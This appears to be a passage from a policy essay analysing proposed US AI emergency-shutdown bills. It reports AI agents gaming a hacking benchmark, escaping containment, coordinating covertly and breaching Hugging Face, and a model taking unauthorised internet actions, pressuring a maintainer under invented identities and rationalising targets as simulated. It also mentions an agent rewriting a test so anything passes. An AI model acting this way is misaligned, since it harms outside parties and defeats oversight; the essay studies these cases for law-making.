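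The phrase "developer or operator" is also ambiguous. It could refer to a goal that neither of them intended, or to a goal that at least one of them did not intend. When a customer builds a fraud service on a model, the customer intends the goal and the developer does not. The fraud is therefore a loss of control only on the second reading, which would make every forbidden use of a model a loss of control. The drafters presumably meant the first reading, and could have made that clear by writing "neither".

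### Ordinary malfunction

Read literally, the definition also covers many everyday failures. A common one is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that current frontier models still do this, mostly through simple shortcuts such as finding the answers on a public website.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that keeps failing an automatic check, and the agent rewrites the check so that anything passes. This is arguably a covered incident, because the agent aimed to pass the check rather than make the program work, and nobody intended that goal. If a company's agents do ten million jobs a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong like this, the company has 1,000 covered incidents a day, any of which would permit an order.

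A condition that every large developer meets every day does not restrain an official, who can choose the company first and find the incident afterwards. This is true even though an order has to be proportionate and no sensible official would shut down a model over such an incident. Orders would raise the same suspicion as the June order against Anthropic, except that a statute would now authorize them. The bill forgives "de minimis" violations that a company corrects within 30days, but that clause covers a company's breaches of its own duties and does not narrow what counts as an incident.

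### Whether anyone can regain control

Other official texts use "loss of control" for something much worse. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in 2025, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The coding agent meets neither description, since the programmer can close it.

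Those texts describe a risk to study and prevent, and were not written to set out emergency powers. The "no clear path" version would come too late to be much use as a trigger, because the order would go to a company that had no way to regain control of its system and so could not obey.

The EU wording is more promising because it includes the word "reliably". A developer that needs three attempts to stop a system has some control over it, but not reliable control. A statute could make this testable by requiring the government to show that a system acted without permission and that its operator either failed to stop it by ordinary means or did not notice for, say, 24 hours. The 24-hour limit is arbitrary, but investigators can use logs to check both parts of the test without having to determine the system's goals.

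### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known case of AI models escaping a test environment and hacking another company.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the trouble began in May during training runs. Agents without internet access needed files they could not reach. Some began leaving notes for one another in an internal service OpenAI used to distribute software, and by 26 May some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what it meant. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym,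 a test of how well models can break into software, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out completely. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and closed the routes it knew about. It resumed its cyber testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

Over the next few days they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them, along with previously unknown software flaws, to break into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took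 part.

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grader would require more, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents came across the discussion and declined to join in.

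Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. The company had detected the intrusion, closed the flaws and used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Its staff correctly concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from end to end, but they could not tell which model it was and had no reason to guess that it was being tested. This case illustrates that investigators can learn much more from logs about what a system did than about what it was trying to achieve.

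On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff made the connection only after another alarm on 19 July. They stopped the test runs, told Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

For twelve days, agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had authorised or understood, but staff were able to stop the runs once they tried. OpenAI therefore never lost control under a definition that requires control to be beyond recovery, although it had lost control by 9 July under the 24-hour version.

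### The breach under the Kill Switch Act

The government would first have to identify an unintended goal, and OpenAI's accounts contain evidence both for and against one. The company's lawyers would cite its July disclosure, in which OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", the job it had set them. On that account, the goal was intended and only the methods were not. The government's lawyers would cite the account from late August, in which OpenAI described actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and quoted an agent's remark that the group had drifted away from the original challenge.

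A law should not depend on that argument. People were alarmed that the agents went where they had no permission to go, and Hugging Face would have been no better off if the agents' goal had been proper. Two of the bill's four examples already include the words "without authorization". If the drafters made unauthorised action the test and dropped the reference to goals, the breach would plainly qualify, and far fewer routine mistakes would.

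The testing exclusion is the bigger obstacle. The bill applies it twice, once to all covered incidents and again in the definition of loss of control. ExploitGym began as a test, but whether it was still one when the agents reached Hugging Face depends on how a court reads "red-teaming or other structured testing".

The government would first cite the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment and a simulation of real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were neither under OpenAI's control nor a simulation. The exclusion exists so that engineers can provoke bad behaviour safely, and that reason no longer applies once a system starts acting on people who never agreed to take part. On this reading, the test ended on 8 July at the latest, when the agents got out, and the Secretary could have issued an order from then on.

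OpenAI's lawyers would rely on the word "other". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three conditions, so "other structured testing" must fail at least one of them, which could well be the controlled environment. The ExploitGym runs were still going when the agents went to Hugging Face to look for ExploitGym's answers. On this reading, the exclusion still applies when a test leaves its controlled environment, and the Secretary could not have acted.

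The company's argument fits the text better than one might expect. It also leads to an absurd result, because the exclusion covers more real-world damage when a developer's containment is worse. A judge would probably look for a way to reject the argument, but an official who needs an order the same day cannot count on that.

The exclusion does not mention training. OpenAI's agents first went out of bounds during training runs in May, when they had done no serious harm, yet this omission means that episode fits the bill's wording better than the breach of Hugging Face does.

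OpenAI never offered the research model to customers. If a court applied the bill's availability and revenue tests to each model separately, the Secretary might have had a case against GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that played a minor part, but none against the research model, which did most of the damage.

### The British test of Mythos 5

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident, which it described in August in its *Incident Report*. It had set several models a hacking challenge over 122 runs, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting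 harm. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. By the institute's account, the agent was only trying to solve the challenge. Like OpenAI's agents, it took improper steps towards a proper goal, so a definition of loss of control based on unintended goals again fits poorly.

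Anthropic's October report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company regarded the conduct as severe. The institute published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the same day. In it, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's working notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked when allowed to continue the task. It attacked in three of 25 runs even when a section in the notes told it not to. Six of the seven models in the comparison showed some version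 of this gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning that its targets were simulated, on grounds that the researchers judged plainly invalid. An investigator who read the full chain of thought would find the model reasoning that nobody real was involved, but if questioned afterwards, the model might say it knew the attack was harmful. Neither account settles what the model was trying to do, which makes a legal finding about its intentions difficult, though the record of its actions is fairly clear. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that such reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it, so a monitor could fail without the system having subverted anything.

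The findings come from simulations of one kind of task, and the researchers could not say whether Anthropic's training of the model was the cause. The institute had cautioned in August that it was describing a few events under very specific conditions, and that there was no clear sign of anything similar in ordinary use.

### Deployment as the boundary

The bill regulates systems in use and leaves testing alone, but the year's worst known incidents happened in tests. That caution therefore supports the bill's approach less than it might seem to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objected to lumping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, tests at Anthropic and Meta had an internet connection by accident, and the institute had provided one on purpose. In his view, the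 common factor was that nobody was monitoring them.

The bill's term "controlled environment" applies differently to each of these incidents. OpenAI had such an environment until its agents breached it. Anthropic mistakenly thought it had one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told during an outside partner's test that it was in an offline simulation. A set-up mistake had left Claude connected to the internet, and it gained access to real companies' systems. The British institute never meant its environment to be closed. A court might therefore reach a different answer for each of the three incidents, even though they looked much the same to the people affected.

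Evidence also suggests that the released version of a model is often safer than the one used inside the laboratory. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. Customers get those protections, but the agents inside the laboratory did not have them in July. The bill's emergency power therefore does not extend to the laboratory, where the risk was greatest.

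Abolishing the exclusion would be a mistake, because engineers still need to test whether a model will sabotage a dummy off switch. It would be better to base the exclusion on who is affected. An event would count, whether it began in training, testing or use, if the system acted without permission on people or computers outside the exercise. This rule would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer, as well as Anthropic's four cases, but not the dummy switch test.

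This version also has a drawback. If a test's effects spread outside the test environment, the developer could face an order against a product that behaves well with its safeguards on. To avoid this, the order would have to cover only the set-up that failed. After the British incident, for example, halting tests with open internet access and no filters would have dealt with the problem, and the institute had already done that itself.

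### Orders that come too late

A system that can resist its operators may also be able to defeat an order. Under the bill's entry on interference with shutdown, the Secretary may act once a system has sabotaged an instruction to shut down, but the Secretary's main power is then to instruct the company to shut it down. If the system blocked the first instruction, a second one from a higher authority will fail in the same way. Officials could cut the power to a data centre, but that would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

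Nothing that happened in July went that far. But OpenAI's response shows that even a willing company, facing no resistance, can take more than a week to switch everything off. Its staff had begun stopping the test runs by 20 July, and by 23 July they believed they had shut down every workload involving that family of models. They then found one more version still running, and shut it down on 29 July. Under a Kill Switch order, OpenAI could have confirmed in good faith on 23 July that it had complied, while that version was still running.

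So the objection is strong against any trigger that waits for open resistance, but much weaker against an earlier order. In July an order would have worked on any day, and OpenAI didn't need one to stop the runs once it knew what they were doing. For most of the period, neither the company nor the government knew what the runs were doing.

### Acting on precursors

A precursor is an event that tends to come before a loss of control, such as an agent reaching a network it is not allowed to access. OpenAI's agents caused several precursors over six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on them, and OpenAI has accepted that some should have led to an earlier response.

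If the testing exclusion had not applied, the delay could have determined whether the Secretary received a report under the Kill Switch Act before the breach. If the Act's 15 days had started when the internal team saw agents on the internet in late May, the Secretary would have had a report by about 10 June, a month before the breach. If they had started with the alarm on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. If they had started on 20 July, when OpenAI worked out what had happened, it would have been due on 4 August.

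Precursors can also appear before a model is released. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors. The institute ran the tests before the model's public release, and they involved no real victims. The Kill Switch Act would exclude the result.

Precursors are hard to use as triggers because there are so many of them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and a closer review found only the four cases it already knew about and nothing else as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flags. The first scan was deliberately crude, and a web address in a transcript would not by itself justify halting a model. But a statute that listed "unauthorised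 network access" as a trigger would need a filter nearly as good as Anthropic's closer review, and the government has no access to the transcripts.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that avoids some of this. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the staff on call knew that the alarm was real but let the run continue because they did not think it serious enough. The new rule would have required them to stop if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. Pausing one test run loses a few hours of research, so a company can tolerate unnecessary pauses quite often. A law could make a rule like this compulsory and reserve government orders for developers that ignore it.

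A repeated escape is probably the best precursor on which to base a government order. Agents will sometimes get out of bounds, and a developer that notices and closes the gap has shown that it is in control, but a second escape within days shows that it is not. OpenAI repaired its systems on 5 and 6 July, resumed testing on the 7th and had agents on the internet on the 8th, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. Investigators could establish all of this from logs, without having to determine the agents' goals.

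A repeat trigger works only if somebody notices the second escape, and for eleven days nobody did. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain an off switch, but not to run monitors that would alert them when to use it.

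## Stolen model weights as a trigger

An off switch works only on the copy of a model that the developer runs. If somebody steals the weights and copies them to another machine, the stolen copy will keep working even if the developer shuts down its entire service. The thief needs no account that the developer could close, and can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors.

An ordinary emergency order could make things worse. Suppose thieves copied a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to a few partners for defensive security work, and the government responded by halting it. The partners would lose the tool they used to find holes in their networks, while the thieves would still have their copy.

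### What an order can still do

An order could require the developer to freeze access to the weights, so that nobody can read or move the file without special permission. A freeze helps most while the intruder is still inside the network, since he may have only part of the file or may be waiting for the next model. The order could also require the developer to preserve its logs, which companies often delete after a while to save space. It could require the developer to check its other models too, because an intruder who reached one set of weights may have passwords to the rest.

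The most useful order might go to cloud and data-centre operators rather than the developer, because they could look for the stolen file and cut off the customer running it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A single server with eight recent AI chips has just about enough memory to run it, so a thief who owns one doesn't need to rent hardware. But a thief who wanted to attack ten thousand companies at once would need far more hardware and would probably rent it. Operators might hesitate to search customers' machines on their own initiative because of privacy law and their contracts, and a statute could protect them from lawsuits when they search under an order.

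Officials could also warn likely targets. If the stolen model is unusually good at breaking into hospital software, the developer can use its own copy to find the same weaknesses, and hospitals can fix them before the thief exploits them. This is another reason to leave the developer's copy running. Officials don't need an emergency power to issue a warning, but they do need the developer to tell them what the model can do.

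The two House bills of July authorise little of this.

| Measure after a theft | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze access to the weights | Perhaps, but only after a covered incident | Only by restricting the developer's own use |
| Preserve logs | Yes, but only after a covered incident | Not in the sponsors' summary |
| Secure the developer's other models | Perhaps, as a proportionate action after a covered incident | Perhaps, as a condition for lifting an order |
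| Make cloud operators find and stop the copy | No, unless the operator is itself the company "at issue" | No, an order restricts only the developer's activities |
| Warn likely targets | No, the developer must tell only operators and users | Not in the sponsors' summary |

In the House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act, access to model weights counts as a trigger only when the model itself obtains it. The Secretary of Homeland Security therefore gains no power to act when a spy copies the weights onto a drive, but might when an agent opens its own weights, even if it does nothing with them.

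The Act would probably apply once the thief's copy had caused ten deaths. But the order has to go to "the covered entity at issue", and a thief is unlikely to meet the revenue test for being one. The Secretary could therefore probably give orders only to the developer, which has no control over the copy.

The FRONTIER Act makes unauthorised access to weights reportable, but an order still requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk from the developer's own activities. The Act also allows federal bodies to act on the ground of catastrophic risk only through the emergency section. This rule could hinder other remedies, because a stolen copy is still a frontier model. Read strictly, the Act would prevent the government from using the emergency section or any other power against the copy on that ground.

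The government could still treat the theft as a crime. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove malicious software from hundreds of hacked American computers, and a judge might approve something similar for a stolen model on an American server, though an American warrant would not work in a data centre abroad. One sentence exempting stolen copies from the exclusivity clause would still help the government avoid an unnecessary argument in court.

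A thief who retrained the stolen model might count as a frontier developer, because the bill adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later training. The Secretary could then, in theory, send him an order, but officials who knew where to find him could arrest him instead.

### From an attempted break-in to a working copy

"Theft of model weights" could refer to anything from an attempted break-in to an attack that uses the stolen model. A trigger clause has to distinguish between an attempted intrusion, unauthorised access, confirmed copying, and use of the copy.

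Attempts to steal weights are too common to justify an order. According to a report by the security company CrowdStrike, summarised by Tech Jack Solutions (2026), five groups linked to China were carrying out targeted intrusions against AI and technology firms. Companies can often detect an attempt immediately, because the defence that stops it also records it. But the evidence might be a blocked login or a suspicious email to an engineer, which doesn't show that anyone got near the weights.

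Unauthorised access means an intruder reached a system holding the weights. It is harder to detect, partly because intruders can log in with stolen but valid accounts, a technique on CrowdStrike's list. The intruder then appears in the log as an employee doing his job, and investigators have to notice the odd hour or the unfamiliar machine. Even when they are sure an intruder got in, they may not know whether he took anything.

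The best evidence of copying is usually a record of data leaving the network. The one-terabyte file in the earlier example contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so over a connection of one gigabit per second a thief could copy it in

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

If the developer limited outgoing traffic from those servers to ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days. Developers can impose such limits because they can keep the weights on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a company's research know-how, which is scattered across documents, conversations and people's heads. A patient thief might still send out five gigabytes a day among ordinary traffic and finish in 200 days. The thief would probably also encrypt the data, so investigators could see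 how much had left but would have to infer what it was.

There is no reliable figure for how long it takes to detect a theft of weights, because few thefts have come to light and the most skilled may never be detected. Detection times in related cases vary widely. In May 2022 a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Google discovered the uploads around the end of 2023, about 19 months after the first. When Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, somebody posted them online within about a week. That leak became public almost immediately, but by then it was too late to contain.

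Use of the copy is easy to detect if the thief sells access to it, because the developer can ask the suspicious service unusual questions and compare the answers with its own model's. Private use may leave no evidence until somebody gets hurt, and perhaps not even then. Hugging Face learned whose models had attacked it in July only because OpenAI came forward, and a thief would have no reason to do that.

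These differences should affect what officials can order. Unauthorised access is enough to justify making a company keep its logs, which costs very little. Ordering cloud operators to search their customers' machines is much more intrusive and should require good evidence of copying. Waiting for proof that the thief has used the model would use up most of the time in which a search or a warning could prevent harm.

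### What the thief gains

A theft is an emergency only if it lets the thief do something dangerous that he couldn't do before. That depends on the model's abilities and on which models anyone can already download. If a stolen model is only slightly better at hacking than one whose weights are public, the theft puts the public in little extra danger, though it is a serious commercial loss for the developer.

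The most useful comparison is between the stolen model and the best public model, both with safeguards off. Officials could give both the same dangerous-capability evaluations. The difference in scores would be small for many commercial models, since China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States, according to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The difference would probably be larger for unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the theft of these models is the real risk to American interests.

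The thief's advantage also shrinks with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that trend held, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with an eighth as many. By then somebody may well have published an equally capable model, in which case an order to search for the stolen one would serve no purpose. The LLaMA leak lost its importance even faster, because less than five months later Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

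Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them. A competent rival could therefore benefit from a stolen model even after public models had caught up with it. That is a good reason to investigate the theft and prosecute the thief, but a weak reason for an emergency order, because an order cannot undo what the rival has already learned.

### Distillation and open release

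Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

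Someone who distills a model never obtains its weights and usually ends up with a weaker model. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that foreign actors could not replicate the full capabilities of American AI through distillation. A thief who copies the weights has the model's full capabilities from the first day.

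A shutdown would work against distillation, because the distiller needs continued access to the developer's service. But it would also cut off every honest customer, when the developer could block the offending accounts instead. To find those accounts, companies must connect evidence across identities, infrastructure and routes of access, according to eSecurity Planet, presumably because each account can look like an ordinary customer's. An essay in Just Security recommends placing the firms responsible on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and imposing sanctions in stages. Those measures seem better suited than a shutdown to a commercial practice that goes on for months.

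A trigger that uses the word "theft" could cover more than stolen weights. The same essay quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, describing the practice as "theft via distillation". If a statute permitted an order after "theft of a frontier model", officials might be able to halt an American product because a foreign competitor had used its answers to train another model. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule avoids this problem by referring to access to, modification of or exfiltration of "the model weights".

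A deliberate release is as permanent as a theft, since the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. However, the developer chooses the date, so the government has a chance to intervene beforehand. The House's July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of deployment also includes making a model available for copying. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore block a planned release that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though the same section does almost nothing about a thief who posts the same weights.

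### A trigger for confirmed theft

Congress could let officials issue an order once it was confirmed that someone had copied a model above a set capability level. Officials would not have to predict a catastrophe or connect it to anything the developer was doing, and they could issue the order while the thief was still setting up servers to run the model. The capability level would exclude thefts that hardly matter. It would have the same problems as other thresholds based on evaluations, but the developer will often have tested the model before the theft, so officials could start with those results.

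One objection is that such a trigger punishes the victim. After a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most valuable asset, the company's own government would halt its product. The company may also have been unable to prevent the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker, and conclude that some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help. Their subject is research know-how, which is harder to protect than weights, but a company would probably need help protecting both from a determined state.

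Fear of an order would also discourage companies from disclosing breaches, which they are already reluctant to do. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, though not the models themselves. The company told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The public learned of the break-in only from press reports in July 2024.

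The penalties in the FRONTIER Act would not overcome that reluctance if a report could lead to a shutdown. A "very large" developer takes in more than $5 billion over three years, or over $4.5 million a day. The maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A company that earned most of its revenue from the stolen model might find it cheaper to hide the theft and pay the fine than to report it and have the model shut down, and it would pay the fine only if somebody found out.

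The statute could answer most of this objection by barring officials from halting the developer's own service because of a theft alone. The trigger would then permit only orders to secure the weights, preserve evidence and find the copy. Officials could still require a short interruption if that was the only way to get an intruder out of the developer's network. Some companies would still worry about bad publicity, but the Kill Switch Act would help by exempting the nonpublic information they submit from freedom-of-information laws.

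The word "confirmed" creates another problem, because a company can avoid confirming a theft by stopping its investigation. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule helps, since the duty to report begins with unauthorised access, even if no one has established that anything was copied. A law should also require developers to record everything that leaves the servers holding their weights, and to keep those records for years rather than weeks. Google could trace Ding's uploads back to May 2022 only because it still had the records.

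## Warnings from intelligence agencies, developers and staff

OpenAI employees raised concerns about how the company monitored its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats sent the company on 29 October. They wrote that two employees had told executives OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

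That warning was early and correct. But if the two employees had gone to the government instead, an official would have had only their opinion, which the company would probably have disputed. How far an official should trust a warning depends on what the person giving it can see and what they stand to gain or lose from an order.

### How intelligence analysts express doubt

American intelligence analysts judge separately how likely a threat is and how confident they are in that estimate. A 2015 directive that covers all the agencies ties certain phrases to ranges of probability, such as 20 to 45% for "unlikely", 55 to 80% for "likely" and 80 to 95% for "very likely". Confidence is rated high, moderate or low, and depends mainly on the quality of the evidence. Anyone can have high confidence, for example, that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The directive tells analysts not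 to put both judgments in one sentence, because readers confuse them.

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce receives two reports about groups planning to use a particular model to attack water systems. Analysts think the first attack is likely, but they have low confidence because they have only one informant. They think the second is unlikely, with high confidence, because they have read the plotters' messages and most of the group wants to call it off. The second report is probably the better ground for an order, though many readers would find the first more alarming, because the evidence is solid and even a 20% chance of poisoned water is serious. A trigger that required only "credible intelligence" would let an official cite either the likelihood or the confidence, whichever sounded stronger, so a statute should require both in writing.

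Intelligence agencies can be wrong even when they are highly confident. In October 2002, US agencies wrongly told Congress with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

Intelligence agencies also tend to know more about people than about models. They may learn that a group plans to use a model without knowing whether it would help the group much. The dispute in June was about how much help a model would give, which evaluators are better placed to judge.

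The AI Kill Switch Act makes little use of intelligence agencies' skill at forecasting threats. Under the House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Director of National Intelligence, but only in deciding whether an incident "has occurred". An intercepted message might help prove that a system had resisted a shutdown, but a forecast that somebody would attack a water system next week would not permit an order, however good the evidence.

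### Secret evidence in court

An intelligence warning is hard to contest because the government often won't reveal how it knows. The best-known American ruling on this problem concerns wind farms.

In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. A government committee that reviews foreign investments told Ralls to stop building. In September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects, saying that its ownership might threaten national security. Neither the committee nor the president showed Ralls the evidence. Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had denied it due process. The company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but the government could keep the classified evidence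 secret. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. The two sides settled in 2015.

An AI developer could probably make the same argument. The government would have to hand over a test result it had relied on but could withhold an informant's report, so if the order rested only on the report, the developer would get almost nothing to answer. Judges also tend to defer to officials' predictions about national security, so a developer in that position would have little chance of winning even if the informant had made everything up.

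The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires much more disclosure than the Ralls ruling. Under the House of Representatives text, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at the expedited hearing. The hearing clause makes no exception for classified material, although the same section lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex and redact published orders. A developer that received an order on 1 March could apply for a hearing by 11 March, and the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. An agency with an informant inside a terrorist group would have to either risk the developer learning of him within weeks or refuse to let the Secretary use his report.

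A court might read some protection for secrets into the clause, but the drafters should decide this themselves. The foreign-investment law now lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, which protects the informant but leaves nobody to challenge the informant's account. Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue against it but generally can't discuss it with the person they represent.

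In an AI case, an engineer with a security clearance would probably be more useful than a lawyer with one, because the weak point in the government's case may be technical. Several big developers do classified work and presumably already employ such engineers. The engineer could tell the hearing that the model can't do what the informant described, without learning who the informant was.

### Developers' duties to report risk

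California requires developers to report some dangers before an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Under *SB 53*, the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The FRONTIER Act would have developers send similar reports to the Under Secretary for AI Security. The focus on internal use is sensible, because a company's own staff often use its most capable models before customers do, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release.

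The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes a broader reporting duty than the bill contains. According to the summary, large developers must report catastrophic risk from their models, "including internal use". The bill requires the Under Secretary to set up a channel for reports on any such risk, but the only risk reports it clearly requires developers to send are the periodic summaries about internal use. A danger to the public from a released model could therefore fall outside the duty.

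Even for internal use, the timing is poor. If a developer sent its summary on 31 March and found a frightening new ability on 2 April, the next summary would not be due until about the end of June. The bill's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for developers would not help, because both start only when there is an incident. A very large developer's outside assessor must send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that its earlier approval no longer holds, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But the assessor can do neither until it learns of the new ability.

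Congress could close the gap by requiring a company to submit a short notice within, say, three days of its senior safety staff concluding that a model poses a new catastrophic risk. It should also forbid false statements in that notice. The bill bans knowingly inaccurate statements only in the public reports that accompany new models, although lying to a federal agency is usually already a crime.

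### A developer's warning about itself

When a company reports that its own model is dangerous, the report is usually more believable because it goes against the company's interests. The company also knows the model better than anyone else. These are good reasons to let officials act on its word.

A company that believes its own warning can usually stop the model without a government order. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An order would be useful mainly for keeping a model off if the company later changed its mind, perhaps because a competitor had released a better one. It could also settle a dispute inside a company where the safety team wanted a halt and the sales team did not.

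The warning would have to concern a particular model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September urging the whole industry to slow down, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about human extinction. If general warnings like these were enough, an official could use Amodei's essay to halt Anthropic's products. Executives would quickly stop writing such essays, and the public would lose a useful source of information. The official might also be acting in bad faith, since President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" that same month.

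A specific, signed warning from a developer should therefore be enough to justify a temporary order holding the developer to the restriction it says is necessary. If the company says that a model is too dangerous to have internet access, the government could require it to keep the model offline. The government would need more evidence to shut down the company's other products. If a warning alone could justify broader orders, lawyers would advise companies never to put one in writing.

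### A developer's warning about a rival

The June order against Anthropic began with research by Amazon, which makes its own AI models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Amazon therefore stood to lose from the halt as well as gain. No public evidence shows that its researchers acted in bad faith. Rivals can be excellent at finding flaws because they have skilled staff and no wish to protect the product.

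A rival developer that reports a danger loses nothing if the government halts the system, and may gain its customers. An official should ask the rival for its exact method, have someone else repeat the test, and try the same prompts on the rival's own models. According to Anthropic, much weaker models could do what alarmed the government in June. A day or two of testing could have checked that before the order rather than after it.

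### What staff can see and whom they can tell

Managers may not pass on everything their staff notice. Engineers know which monitors have been switched off and which alarms nobody has followed up. But an engineer who reads one alarming transcript may not know that another team has already added a filter. Outside evaluators have a similar problem, since they see mostly what the company chooses to show them.

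SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have the power to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection does not cover a salesperson who learns of such a danger, or a safety researcher who reports it to a newspaper or an outside evaluator, though other employment laws might help them.

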